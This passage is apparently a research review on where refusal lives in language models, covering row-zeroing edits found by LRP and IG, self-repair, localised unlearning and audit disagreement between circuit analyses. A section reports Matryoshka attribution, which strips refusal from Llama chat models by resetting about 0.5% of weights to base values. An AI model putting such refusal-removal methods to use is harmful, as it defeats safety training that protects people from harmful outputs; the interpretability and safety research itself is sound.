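The test should cover the 2% and 0.5% edits as well as the 1% sets, since only those edits are known to raise refusal.

Eswar and colleagues ran a similar test for ordinary language. They listed the 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's rows that each method ranked least important, then zeroed only the rows on both lists. Perplexity rose only from 10.6 to 10.7. Zeroing the rows found only on LRP's list raised it to 28.0, and zeroing those found only on IG's list raised it to 28.3, although each of these sets should be about half the size of the shared one. Rows on both lists were evidently much safer to remove than rows on only one.

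Eswar and colleagues conclude instead that the rows on which the methods disagree carry the stronger signal. They point out that removing LRP's separate rows did less damage than removing the consensus selector's 30%, which raised perplexity to 66. But by their description, LRP's separate rows make up only about 10% of the model. When the consensus selector removed 10%, perplexity was 16.2, lower than the 28.0 for LRP's separate rows. They also note that, at the other end of the ranking, zeroing the separate rows LRP ranked most important did more damage than zeroing the consensus rows. But perplexity was in the millions in both cases, so both models were already useless and the difference means little.

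Nobody has reported the equivalent test for refusal, so the 1,530 shared rows could be responsible for most of the effect of each method's rows. The low overlap would then mainly describe the rows that have the least effect.

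## Copies, chains and sums: why disjoint sets can each suffice

Suppose the shared rows matter little, and the rows unique to LRP and those unique to IG each raise refusal on their own. We would then have two completely disjoint edits that are each sufficient. This wouldn't show that the model contains spare parts, because at least three structures allow disjoint sufficient edits and only one of them includes spares.

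### Three structures that allow disjoint edits

In a chain, the model complies only if parts A, B and C all work. Deleting any one of them makes it refuse, so each deletion is a sufficient edit, and the three edits are disjoint even though the chain contains no duplicate parts. The gate row and up row of an MLP neuron form a small chain of this kind.

In a sum, many rows each contribute a little. Let the compliance margin be the refusal margin with its sign reversed, so that the model complies when it is above zero. Suppose that 93 rows each add 0.1 to this margin, and that everything else in the model adds a constant −6.3:

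compliance margin = 93 × 0.1 − 6.3 = 3.0

Zeroing any 31 of these rows lowers the margin by 3.1, to −0.1, and the model refuses. The 93 rows divide into three disjoint sets of 31, and zeroing any one set is enough to make the model refuse. A random control can still fail to produce a refusal. If the model has another 907 rows that don't affect the margin, 31 rows drawn at random from all 1,000 will include about three of the 93, and zeroing them will lower the margin by only about 0.3.

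With copies, two separate routes can each produce compliance, one through A1 and then A2, the other through B1 and then B2. Deleting A1 alone changes nothing because the second route still works, so an edit has to cut both routes. Deleting A1 and B1 does this, and so does deleting A2 and B2, which again gives two disjoint sufficient edits.

Only the copies are redundant in the strict sense that two disjoint sets can each produce the behaviour on their own. The sum can lose any 29 of its 93 rows and still produce compliance, but it needs at least 64. Any two sets of 64 share at least 35 rows, so two disjoint sets of rows from the sum can't both be sufficient.

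*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls chains AND gates, sums ADDER gates and copies OR gates, and combines two interventions to tell them apart. Noising replaces one connection's value in a normal run with its value from an altered prompt. Denoising restores one connection's normal value in a run on the altered prompt. Noising exposes every part of a chain, because losing any part breaks it, but it can miss copies. Denoising exposes copies but can miss chains, and both methods expose sums. Zeroing rows in an intact model resembles noising, so it is poorly suited to finding copies.

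They then checked their labels on IOI, a task in which GPT-2 small must name the right person, by removing one or two connections that lead into the same component. At AND gates, removing two changed the output about as much as removing one. At OR gates, removing one did little. At ADDER gates, removing two did much more than removing one, and these gates also contributed the most to the output. The labels are approximate, because some ADDER connections get the wrong label if one of the two searches keeps many more connections than the other.

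### Path sets and cut sets

The terms path set and cut set come from reliability engineering. A path set is a set of components that keeps a system working when everything else fails. The teaching text *Reliability Block Diagram (RDB)* defines a cut set as a set of components whose failure makes the system fail. An edit that turns compliance into refusal is therefore a cut set of compliance.

*STK3405*, a set of University of Oslo lecture slides by Huseby and Dahl, gives the example of a bridge with five components. A signal can cross through component 1 and then 4, or through 2 and then 5, and component 3 joins the two routes in the middle.

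| Minimal path sets | Minimal cut sets |
|---|---|
| {1, 4} | {1, 2} |
| {2, 5} | {4, 5} |
| {1, 3, 5} | {1, 3, 5} |
| {2, 3, 4} | {2, 3, 4} |

Each cut set in the table shares at least one member with each path set. The same is true of every monotone system, where switching on an extra component never stops the system from working. To prove it, suppose a path set P and a cut set K shared no members.

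1. Switch on only the components in P. The system works, because P is a path set.
2. Switch on everything else except K. The system still works, because it is monotone.
3. Now exactly the components in K are off, so the system must fail, because K is a cut set.

Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other, so P and K must share a member.

It follows that if a monotone system has copies, every cut set must include a member of each copy, and if it has several disjoint cut sets, every path set must include a member of each. Suppose compliance were monotone and the LRP and IG edits had no rows in common. Then any set of rows that could sustain compliance by itself would contain some of LRP's rows and some of IG's. If LRP's rows and IG's were copies of each other, deleting one set would leave the other working, and the model would go on complying. On this reasoning, the success of both edits counts against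 the idea that LRP and IG found duplicates.

Compliance might still have copies elsewhere. The bridge has two disjoint cut sets, {1, 2} and {4, 5}, and also two disjoint path sets, {1, 4} and {2, 5}. A chain also has disjoint cut sets, but only one path set. So we can't tell which kind of system we have just by finding disjoint cut sets.

It also cannot show that refusal has copies, because zeroing rows to obtain refusal finds cut sets of compliance, and none of the edits was designed to make refusal fail. Showing copies would require two disjoint sets that can each sustain refusal, or two that must both be removed before refusal stops.

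### Why language models are not monotone

The proof fails if some components counteract the behaviour. Suppose A and B each add 2 to the compliance margin and D subtracts 3. The intact margin is 1, so the model complies. Deleting A lowers the margin to −1 and the model refuses, so A alone is a cut set. Keeping only B gives a margin of 2 and the model complies, so B alone is a path set. These sets can be disjoint because D is present in the first test and absent from the second. Something similar may explain why one of the two disjoint naming circuits in GPT-2 small worked in isolation, although the model failed when only the other was removed.

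In the refusal experiment, Eswar and colleagues' mean-activation edits lowered the refusal rate on hate prompts. This is direct evidence that compliance isn't monotone, because if it were, zeroing rows could never turn a refusal into a compliant answer.

Opposition of this kind is common. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites an analysis of 18 models in which the total push against the predicted token was typically seven times the push towards it. Components also interact through the rescaling step before each layer, because removing a large contribution changes the scale of all the others. For a real model, the cut-set argument is therefore a reason to doubt that LRP and IG found copies, but it does not prove that they didn't.

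### Self-repair

Deleting one part of a model may also cause another part, which did little in the intact model, to do more. Researchers call this self-repair. The best-known case is from Wang and colleagues' (2023) study of IOI in GPT-2 small. Three "name mover" heads help write the right name to the output, and eight backup heads do more of this work when those three are missing. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that whole layers of Chinchilla 7B compensated for one another, and named this the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024) traced part of self-repair to the rescaling step and part to a few neurons, and concluded that it was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

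Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the GPT-2 case again in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three name movers lowered the margin between the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, which is the pattern copies produce.

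LRP and IG both score the intact model, where a backup may be doing nothing. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant part on any score of that kind. They tested several scores by how often each ranked a real backup head above some other head, where guessing gives 0.5. A variant of IG managed 0.58. Their own score was

growth = effect of removing the head once the name movers are gone − effect of removing it from the intact model

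and it reached 0.94. When they removed three other heads that did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of those particular heads and not to damage in general. They also removed the name movers while holding the backups at their normal outputs, which cost the model a further 0.57 of its margin.

Ahmad and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the refusal study, doubt that backups lie dormant and then switch on. They studied how four chat models judge statements true or false. One or two neurons in each model, which they call the core, were responsible for 53% to 57% of the total effect. They varied the core's signal from its normal value (λ = 1), through a neutral one (λ = 0), to its value for the opposite answer (λ = −1), and measured what later parts contributed at each step:

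contribution = own + γ × λ

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later parts. Of these, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Results at values of λ left out of the fits also fell close to the fitted lines, whereas a part that switched on only after a failure would have produced a step. The researchers conclude that these parts always counteract the core in proportion to its signal, and that deleting the core only stops them from doing so.

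Deleting part of a model can appear to trigger self-repair even when the model has no spare for that part. Suppose the core adds 4 to a score and a later part subtracts half of whatever the core adds, for a total of 2. Deleting the core also removes the subtraction, so the total falls by only 2. A researcher who knew that the core contributed 4 might mistakenly think that something had repaired half of the loss.

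In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten testable heads on IOI followed such a line, all with negative slopes. The backup heads are still useful as spares, however. Their contribution was already positive and roughly tripled after the deletion, and the model still favoured the right name. For practical purposes, a head that can do most of another head's job is a copy, whether it switches on or responds in proportion.

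Both kinds of response can occur in one model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes an experiment on Pythia-410M that removed, one at a time, ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text. The backup heads contributed more and more, while other heads that normally suppress copied words almost stopped doing so. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected later heads did not increase the backups' contribution, so the increase was caused by something other than the loss of that direct input.

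### Dormant features for refusal

Evidence of self-repair in refusal itself comes from sparse autoencoders, tools that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) looked for features that Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B need in order to refuse harmful requests. They found 2,538 in Gemma and 110 in Llama, but 1,656 of Gemma's and 77 of Llama's were inactive on the prompts where they seemed to matter.

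When the researchers left out the inactive features, the intervention stopped refusal on fewer prompts, 103 instead of about 280 in Gemma and 372 instead of about 600 in Llama. They conclude that some features stay dormant until others are suppressed, then take over. This is better evidence of copies than the row edits, because the researchers interfered with refusal rather than with compliance.

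However, some of these features may be artefacts. In Llama, about 74% of them became active on the fixed tokens that surround a request, nearly all on the marker that opens the text. The model processes that marker before it reads the request, so activity there can't reflect whether the request is harmful. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025), several of the same researchers excluded the marker for this reason and because its activations are abnormally large. The Gemma result is more convincing, because strengthening the dormant features there made the model refuse to discuss meditation, so at least some of them can produce refusals.

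Yeo and colleagues also found signs of a chain. Suppressing features that represent harm also suppressed refusal features further along, at a rate of 0.48 in Gemma and 0.51 in Llama, compared with 0.05 and 0.19 for random features. It also lowered the probability that the reply would begin with "I", the usual opening of a refusal, by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama. Refusal could therefore be a chain of stages, with copies or sums within a stage.

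### All 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons

The most thorough test of these structures in a pretrained model is an experiment on two-step questions that Yavuz published in November 2026. He set 12 neurons to the values they take when the model is given the first step's question. He used three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, and each could answer about half of his 20 questions, which left 32 cases in total. In each case he chose the six neurons with the strongest measured effects, and the next six by a gradient-based estimate.

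The full group flipped the model's preference to the first step's answer in 28 of the 32 cases. Yavuz also compared the effect of every subset with the sum of its neurons' individual effects.

| Model | Fit of the additive prediction (R²) | Cases that the full group flipped | Of these, cases with disjoint flipping subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.90 | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.89 | 10 | 7 |
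| Gemma-3-1B | 0.84 | 8 | 7 |

*From Yavuz. An R² of 1 would mean that a scaled sum predicts every subset's effect exactly.*

These groups behaved mostly like sums. The effect grew smoothly as a subset included more neurons, and only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons had a joint effect noticeably different from the sum of their separate effects. If the groups had been chains, one neuron would often have had the full effect, and if they had contained copies, some pairs would have had a far larger effect together than separately.

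A sum also explains why disjoint subsets that each flip the answer were common when the model preferred the right answer by a margin of less than 4 logits, and much rarer at larger margins. In an exactly additive group, two disjoint subsets can both flip the answer only if the group's total effect is more than twice the margin. A group with a total effect of 10 logits could contain two such subsets if the margin were 3, but not if it were 6. Disjoint edits may therefore be better evidence of how close a model was to changing its answer than of how many mechanisms it has.

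The groups weren't exactly additive, since a subset's effect was typically about a fifth smaller than the sum of its neurons' separate effects. In Llama-3.2-1B, the full group's median effect was 1.89 times the margin, so strict additivity would allow disjoint flipping subsets in fewer than half of the 11 cases, but 7 had them. The neurons' effects evidently overlapped somewhat, which is a mild form of redundancy.

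The study is small, with at most 11 questions per model. Yavuz set the cutoff after seeing some of the data, and the cases on either side of it differ in their questions and models as well as their margins. He identified the disjoint subsets from the logits, without checking what text they led the model to write. The most important limitation is that his selection method favoured neurons that have an effect individually, whereas a true copy has no effect until the other copy is removed. His finding that the groups are sums may therefore partly reflect the kind of neuron he looked for.

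### Controls that match the content

The capital-city neurons from Yavuz's other experiment show how much a random control can miss. Besides beating random neurons, they passed three more of the usual checks:

- Adding up the neurons' separate effects predicted the subsets' effects almost perfectly (R² = 0.99).
- The same 12 neurons lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions.
- The subsets kept nearly the same order of effect when he rephrased the questions.

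Only resampling suggested that the neurons supplied a steady signal with no information about any particular city. Consistent with this, one neuron had the strongest effect on all ten original questions.

Yavuz recommends resampling as a content-matched control, in which the new values come from a similar prompt about something else. The neurons from the two-step questions gave a different result on this control, with values from an unrelated question lowering the margin by a median of 85% to 92%. These neurons therefore did depend on content. The drop also means that much of the original effect came from disrupting the right answer and did not require the matching first step.

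Eswar and colleagues compared their refusal edits with edits to random rows, the kind of control that the capital-city neurons passed. The rows they zeroed might carry information about the request or supply a constant push towards compliance regardless of the request. Their paired prompts would make a content-matched control easy to run. Instead of zeroing the rows, a researcher could replace their outputs with those from the matching ordinary prompt, then with those from a different hate prompt. If neither swap changed the refusal margin but zeroing did, the rows would be supplying a constant push.

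### Which structure fits the refusal edits?

A sum of positive and negative terms fits the refusal edits best. Both hate edits to Llama-3.1-8B zeroed thousands of rows, whereas cutting a chain at its narrowest point might take only a few. The effect grew with the size of the edit. With a language penalty of 0.7, zeroing LRP's top 0.5% of rows raised refusal on hate prompts from 0.488 to 0.610, and zeroing its top 2%, which includes those rows, raised it to 0.800. Zeroing some sets lowered refusal instead, which is consistent with some rows promoting refusal and others suppressing it.

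The evidence for a sum is indirect, because a refusal rate can rise gradually even when each prompt flips all at once, if different prompts flip at different points. A chain is also plausible. LRP favoured late rows in this model and IG favoured early ones, so the edits may have broken successive stages of one process. Copies are the least supported explanation for the compliance that the edits removed, but the dormant features leave open the possibility that refusal itself has copies.

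Zeroing both sets of rows in the same model would help distinguish between copies, chains and sums. The table shows the result expected under each structure, using a drop of 3.1 in the compliance margin as the effect of a successful edit.

| Structure | LRP's rows zeroed | IG's rows zeroed | Both zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Sum | 3.1 | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| Copies | 0 | 0 | 3.1 |

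*Predicted fall in the compliance margin, with invented numbers.*

The researcher should measure the margin rather than the refusal rate, because a rate already above 80% has little room to rise. Rows that appear in both sets should count towards only one, or a sum will look like a chain. Zeroing both sets also does more general damage than zeroing one, so a fair comparison would combine LRP's rows with an equal number of random rows that matter just as little for language.

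Smaller edits would make the test more informative. If half of LRP's rows and half of IG's together lower the margin about as much as either full set, the two sets probably contribute to one total. If two small edits have almost no effect separately but a large effect together, each has probably disabled one of two copies.

To test whether refusal has copies, a researcher would need to start with prompts that the model already refuses. They would suppress two candidate sources of refusal, first separately and then together, and compare the changes in the refusal margin. One source might be dormant in the intact model, so Gong and colleagues' growth score would find it better than LRP or IG. Suppressing the other source while holding the suspected backup at its normal output would then show whether the backup was keeping the refusal going.

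## Whether location matters when a behaviour is trained in

Eswar and colleagues installed refusal by zeroing rows, which can only remove what the model already had. Training can also add something new, so it might install the same behaviour in parts of the model that had nothing to do with it before. Most experiments on this question concern facts rather than refusal, because factual answers are easier to check.

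### Tracing a fact and editing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compares where GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, seems to store a fact with where an edit best changes that fact. It makes this comparison for 652 facts that the model gets right.

They looked for the stored fact with causal tracing, a form of patching. In one example about the Space Needle, GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the token vectors for "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the normal MLP outputs in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the probability returns:

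tracing effect = (probability with layers restored − probability with noise) ÷ (normal probability − probability with noise)

To change the fact, they used ROME, a method that adjusts the down matrix of one MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase it achieved:

rewrite score = (new probability of the false answer − old probability) ÷ (1 − old probability)

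Tracing effects were poor predictors of rewrite scores, although they should predict them well if it is best to edit a fact where the model stores it. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's usual target, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

Those two percentages overstate the result. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. A second set of experiments provides better evidence. Hase and colleagues used four editing methods and also tried erasing and strengthening facts. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

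Hase and colleagues think tracing shows where a model carries information while processing a prompt, not where a change would best alter the answer, so they don't conclude that tracing is wrong. Their explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do", since an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute.

A defender of localisation can reply that tracing may have pointed to the wrong layers. Hase and colleagues got similar results with a second localisation method, but that one could be wrong too. To settle this, researchers need a model in which they already know where the facts are stored.

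### Unlearning in the right place and the wrong one

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) built such models. Unlearning is further training that aims to remove some of a model's knowledge without harming the rest. Many unlearning methods first identify the parameters that seem to hold the knowledge, then train only those.

Lee and colleagues first tested three existing localisation methods on questions about invented authors. For each method, they trained the 10% of the model's value vectors that it selected and compared the result with training a random 10%. A value vector is the column of a down matrix that an MLP neuron adds to the residual stream.

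| How they chose the vectors | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| Activations | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 |

*Trade-off between forgetting and retention, from Lee and colleagues. Higher is better.*

Random selection did best on both models, though its lead over WAGLE on Llama was within the variation between random draws. Lee and colleagues had to adapt WAGLE and MemFlex to score value vectors, which may have put those two methods at a disadvantage.

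They then planted facts in a known place:

1. They trained a model on the facts it should keep, changing all its weights.
2. They picked a random 10% of the value vectors and trained only those on the facts it should later forget.
3. They made the model unlearn these facts by training either the same 10% or a different random 10%.

The experiment compared the two regions using four unlearning methods, two models and two measures. The right region did better in 9 of the 16 comparisons, about what chance would give, and none of the differences was close to statistical significance (every p-value was above 0.3). With five random seeds per comparison, the experiment could have missed a small advantage but should have detected a large one.

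These methods mostly judge a model by its final output, which may be too indirect a signal for training to benefit from the right location. Lee and colleagues tested this by training the value vectors to reproduce, layer by layer, the MLP outputs of the model from step 1, which had never seen the facts to be forgotten. Training the wrong region matched those outputs about as well as training the right one.

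They acknowledge that a model whose facts were confined to a few frozen-off vectors is artificial, and that the result may not hold when training changes every weight. They also studied only MLPs.

### Forgetting an answer and erasing it

A second experiment with planted facts suggests that location can still matter. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained personal details of invented people into models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the eligible weights, with no overlap. They intended the models to forget the details of three groups and keep those of the other three.

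After unlearning, they measured how well each method had targeted the weights that held the facts to be forgotten. A score of 0.5 means no targeting and 1 means perfect targeting. SimNPO, the best of three existing methods, scored 0.515 for email addresses in the smaller model. Yet it suppressed the addresses nearly as well as an "oracle" that could change only the weights that held them. So far, this agrees with Lee and colleagues.

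The difference appeared when the researchers tried to recover the forgotten details. They briefly trained the unlearned models on other people's details, then prompted the models 200 times for each forgotten person's details. The oracle leaked the fewest email addresses, SimNPO leaked more, and the other two methods leaked many more. For phone numbers and driver's licences, however, the oracle and SimNPO were equally resistant.

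The main comparison didn't include the control that Lee and colleagues used, which here would mean using the oracle's method to train only a random set of weights of the same size. Some of the oracle's advantage may therefore come from its training method or from changing fewer weights.

Still, the two studies are compatible, because a model can stop giving an answer without losing the information behind it. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that existing unlearning methods barely change the vectors that encode a concept and mostly suppress them while the model runs. Directly ablating those vectors removed the knowledge and made the model less vulnerable to attacks. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2025) also defends localisation, but looks for components tied to a specific, interpretable mechanism.

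The LRP and IG edits produced similar refusal rates on hate prompts, but further training might likewise undo one much more easily than the other.

### Why many sets of weights can learn the same thing

Suppose training can change a model's weights only along k randomly chosen directions. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest k at which training works nearly as well as it would if every weight could change freely (a common threshold is 90% of full performance). If the intrinsic dimension is small compared with the number of weights, many different subspaces contain a solution.

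Suppose a model has three weights. If the behaviour requires the weights to satisfy one linear equation, the solutions form a plane, and almost any line through the starting point will hit it. If the behaviour requires two independent equations, the solutions form a line. A random line through the starting point will almost certainly miss it, but almost any plane through that point will cross it. In general, a random k-dimensional subspace through the starting point almost always contains a solution to d independent linear equations when k is at least d. Real networks are roughly linear only for small changes to the weights, so this rule is only a guide to how they behave.

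In a special case, we train only a subset of the weights, called a mask, and freeze the rest, so the directions line up with individual weights. Suppose a behaviour imposes 100 conditions on a model with a million weights. We could divide the weights into 10,000 disjoint sets of 100, and training any one set could install the behaviour, provided the weights in that set affect the 100 conditions in sufficiently different ways.

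A set of weights may be able to produce a behaviour and still be a poor choice for training it. Suppose we need to raise a score by 10, and the score rises by the sum of the changes to the weights. If we train 100 weights, each needs to change by only 0.1, but a single weight would have to change by 10. Bigger changes can take longer to learn and are more likely to disturb other behaviour. Protecting other behaviour also adds conditions. If the new behaviour sets 100 conditions and 50 other outputs must stay the same, the weights must meet 150 conditions, and sets of 100 weights are generally too small to do so.

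The experiments with planted facts show that random masks can work. Lee and colleagues chose 10% because training that share of the value vectors taught the model the new facts about as well as training everything. Boglioni and colleagues stored personal details in all six of their random masks with little effect on general abilities, though the smaller model memorised fewer details.

Qi and colleagues found that which weights they trained barely affected how well a Llama 3 chat model learned school mathematics, but greatly affected how much safety it lost. They trained either a random 10% of the weights or the 10% that mattered least for safety. Accuracy rose from 71.1% to 77.8% with the random weights and to 78.0% with the others. The success rate of harmful requests rose from 15.0% to 26.1% with the random weights, but only to 15.6% with the others.

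Location mattered more when Qi and colleagues trained only 1% of the weights for 100 steps to make a base model safer. With one of their training sets, the success rate of harmful requests fell from 41.2% to 7.4% when they trained the weights they identified as critical to safety, but only to 34.8% when they trained random ones. Their method selects weights for which a typical change has a large estimated effect on safety, which gives those weights an advantage in a short run. The experiment doesn't show whether training random weights for longer would work as well.

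Some large subsets of parameters work poorly. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* reports that restricting unlearning to the last two layers gave poor results, even though the gradients there were large. The model's structure also matters. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compared models using the same data and the same three unlearning algorithms. With each algorithm, unlearning did less damage to other knowledge in models that stored different kinds of knowledge more separately.

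### A learned ranking of weight changes

A different question is which of the changes made by a model's actual training account for its behaviour. One could check whether repeated training runs change the same weights, but the raw overlap can mislead. When Arora and colleagues used two versions of reinforcement learning to remove refusal from Llama-3.2-1B, each changed about 45% of the weights, and two random sets of that size would have a Jaccard overlap of 0.29 by chance. Counting changed weights also treats a tiny change the same as a large one.

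Their method, Matryoshka attribution, instead ranks the changes by their effect. They applied it to the differences between Llama chat models and the base models they came from. Each unit is one vector of weights, such as a gate row or the down column of a neuron. The method learns a score S for every unit:

1. Set all the scores to zero.
2. Pick a random number k, from 1 to one less than the number of units.
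3. Turn the scores into mask values between 0 and 1 that add up to k, using α = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(S + c))), where c is whatever constant gives the right total.
4. Move each unit of the chat model a fraction α of the way back to its base-model value.
5. Have the blended model answer harmful requests, and let a judge rate how helpful the answers are.
6. Adjust the scores to make the more helpful answers more likely, then repeat from step 2.

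Suppose three units have scores of 2, 0 and −2. For k = 1, their mask values are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. For k = 2, they are 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every mask value rises as k grows, but the order stays the same, so a single ranking has to work for both small and large sets. The smaller sets sit inside the larger ones like Russian dolls, hence the name.

Arora and colleagues prove that, on average, one step of plain gradient descent in Matryoshka attribution gives scores equivalent to a version of IG. Further training can improve these scores.

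The experiment removes refusal from a model that already has it, the reverse of what Eswar and colleagues did.

| Weights restored to base values | Helpfulness on harmful requests (StrongREJECT) | Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | GSM8K accuracy | Instructions followed (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 0.28 | 80.5% | 74.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.62 | 80.0% | 74.3% |
| 0.5% | 0.78 | 0.97 | 79.5% | 74.7% |
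| 1% | 0.84 | 0.99 | 79.5% | 71.7% |
| All | 0.05 | 0.09 | 16.0% | 21.6% |

*Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with its top-ranked weight changes undone, from Arora and colleagues. StrongREJECT scores run from 0 to 1.*

Resetting 0.5% of the weights to their base values removes most of the refusal, with almost no loss of ability. The harm scores in the last row are low because the base model is bad at following instructions of any kind, not because refusal has returned. In the sample outputs, it repeats the harmful request.

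Restoring the 1% of weights chosen with Expected Gradients, a variant of IG, also removed much of the refusal. The resulting model scored 0.60 on StrongREJECT, but the share of instructions it followed fell to 47.5%. As in the experiments by Qi and colleagues, a poorer choice of weights did more damage to the model's other behaviour.

The selected changes were in different places in the two models Arora and colleagues studied. In the 1B model, they were spread widely, with slightly fewer in the early layers. In the 8B model, they were concentrated in the second quarter of the layers and in the value matrices of the attention layers, and almost none were in the token embeddings.

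The 8B result fits fairly well with the middle-layer value matrices that Qi and colleagues identified. It doesn't match the depths of the LRP or IG rows in the same model, but those rows opposed refusal, so there is no reason to expect a match. The 1B model showed no clear pattern, so a result in one model may not hold in another.

Undoing 1% of the changes is enough to remove refusal, but that doesn't show the same 1% would be enough to create it. To find out, a researcher could apply only those changes to the base model and see whether it starts refusing.

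Arora and colleagues did run tests in this direction for other behaviours. They fine-tuned models on narrow tasks, such as giving bad medical advice or answering French questions in German, then added the ranked changes to the original model a few at a time. Less than 1% of the changes was enough to reproduce the trained behaviour on prompts like those in training. Side effects on other prompts, such as answering English questions in German, usually required more of the changes. For bad medical advice in Qwen 2.5 14B, though, the intended behaviour and the broader misbehaviour appeared together.

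### A place that can learn a behaviour may not have produced it before

In the two-part toy model from the background section, part R adds 2 points for refusing a cleverly worded harmful request, part C adds 3 for complying, and the model complies. Suppose the model also has a third part, D, that adds nothing. We freeze R and C and train D until it adds 2 points for refusal. The model now refuses by 4 to 3, and deleting D makes it comply again.

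An attribution method applied after training would correctly attribute some of the refusal behaviour to D. But D had no role in refusal before training, and it would be a mistake to infer that it did because training it worked. This happened in the experiments with planted facts, where Lee and colleagues removed facts by training value vectors that had played no part in learning them.

Zeroing rows is more informative about the original model than training them. A zeroed row can't learn anything new, so any effect comes from losing what the row already contributed. The success of both the LRP and IG edits is therefore evidence about how Llama-3.1-8B worked before editing. Training both sets of rows to produce refusal would have been much weaker evidence, since the counting argument suggests that many unrelated sets could learn it too.

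A training experiment would still show whether attribution helps researchers choose which weights to train. A researcher could take three copies of the model and train only LRP's rows in one, only IG's rows in another, and a layer-matched random set in the third, using the same number of rows and the same refusal examples. The comparison should cover several training lengths, because the selected rows might learn faster without producing a better final result. It should also measure the damage to other abilities and how easily further training removes the refusals, because the choice of weights has affected these most so far.

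## What non-uniqueness does to claims about mechanisms

A developer who reports the rows LRP selected for refusal has found an edit that works, but an auditor who sees only those rows can't tell that IG would have selected mostly different ones. How much the auditor can conclude depends on how much the result would change if another competent analyst repeated the search. Researchers have measured this variation for circuits and found that it is large.

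### How far can two analysts disagree?

The EU AI Act requires the providers of some AI systems to file technical documentation. Ajay Mahale begins *Explanation Multiplicity* by asking whether two analysts would file compatible explanations if they studied the same system with the same software but made different defensible choices.

Mahale tested this on GPT-2 small and IOI, the task of naming the right person, and varied seven choices. Every option came from published work:

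- the objective used to score connections (seven options)
- the way of replacing connections outside the circuit (seven)
- the altered prompts that supply replacement values (four, which apply to five of the replacement methods)
- the metric for judging a circuit (four)
- the threshold that sets its size (three)
- the wording of the prompts (two)
- the random seed that picks the prompts (five)

One scoring objective crashed on every run, which left 15,840 combinations, or specifications. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of these, and the other 7,561 produced a result.

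A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement for the people who oversee the system. Each statement gave the circuit's dominant layers (early, middle or late) and size (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale did not use a language model for this step because its variability would have added to the differences between circuits.

The flip rate is the share of pairs of specifications that give different statements. If n_c of the N specifications give statement c, then

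flip rate = 1 − Σ n_c × (n_c − 1) ÷ (N × (N − 1))

Suppose ten specifications give statement A six times, B three times and C once. Of the 45 pairs, 27 disagree, so the flip rate is 60%.

For GPT-2 small, the flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the specifications, described a distributed circuit in the early layers. The next most common, from 28.5%, described a sparse circuit in the late layers. An auditor who received both would have contradictory accounts of where the model does one simple task. The circuits had a median Jaccard overlap of 4%.

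| What Mahale held fixed | Pairs of statements that differ |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Replacement method | 70.1% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size, with size also left out of the statement | 27.1% |

*Flip rates from Mahale.*

Agreeing on one setting would therefore not solve the problem, and the replacement method, though the obvious choice, might be the wrong setting to standardise. Together with the altered prompts, it explained 78.8% of the variation in circuit size, but fixing it barely changed the flip rate.

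Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size. The 27.1% is probably the fairest single figure, but it averages over large and small circuits, which gave very different results. In a nearly identical analysis, all the circuits with 5,000 or more connections produced the same statement, while 34% to 58% of pairs differed at each smaller size. The agreement among large circuits means little, because random circuits with 1,000 or more connections also all produced one statement. These random circuits touch every head and MLP in the model, so their statements can hardly vary.

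The circuits still carry some information. At a fixed size, 27.5% of their statements differed, against 42.3% for random circuits.

### Are the circuits interchangeable?

Two circuits can look different and still do the same job, as in the phantom specialisation that an earlier study found between circuits for rare and common words. If that were happening here, two circuits should get the same prompts right and wrong. Mahale's circuits agreed on 60.3% of prompts, but that figure needs to be compared with the agreement expected by chance.

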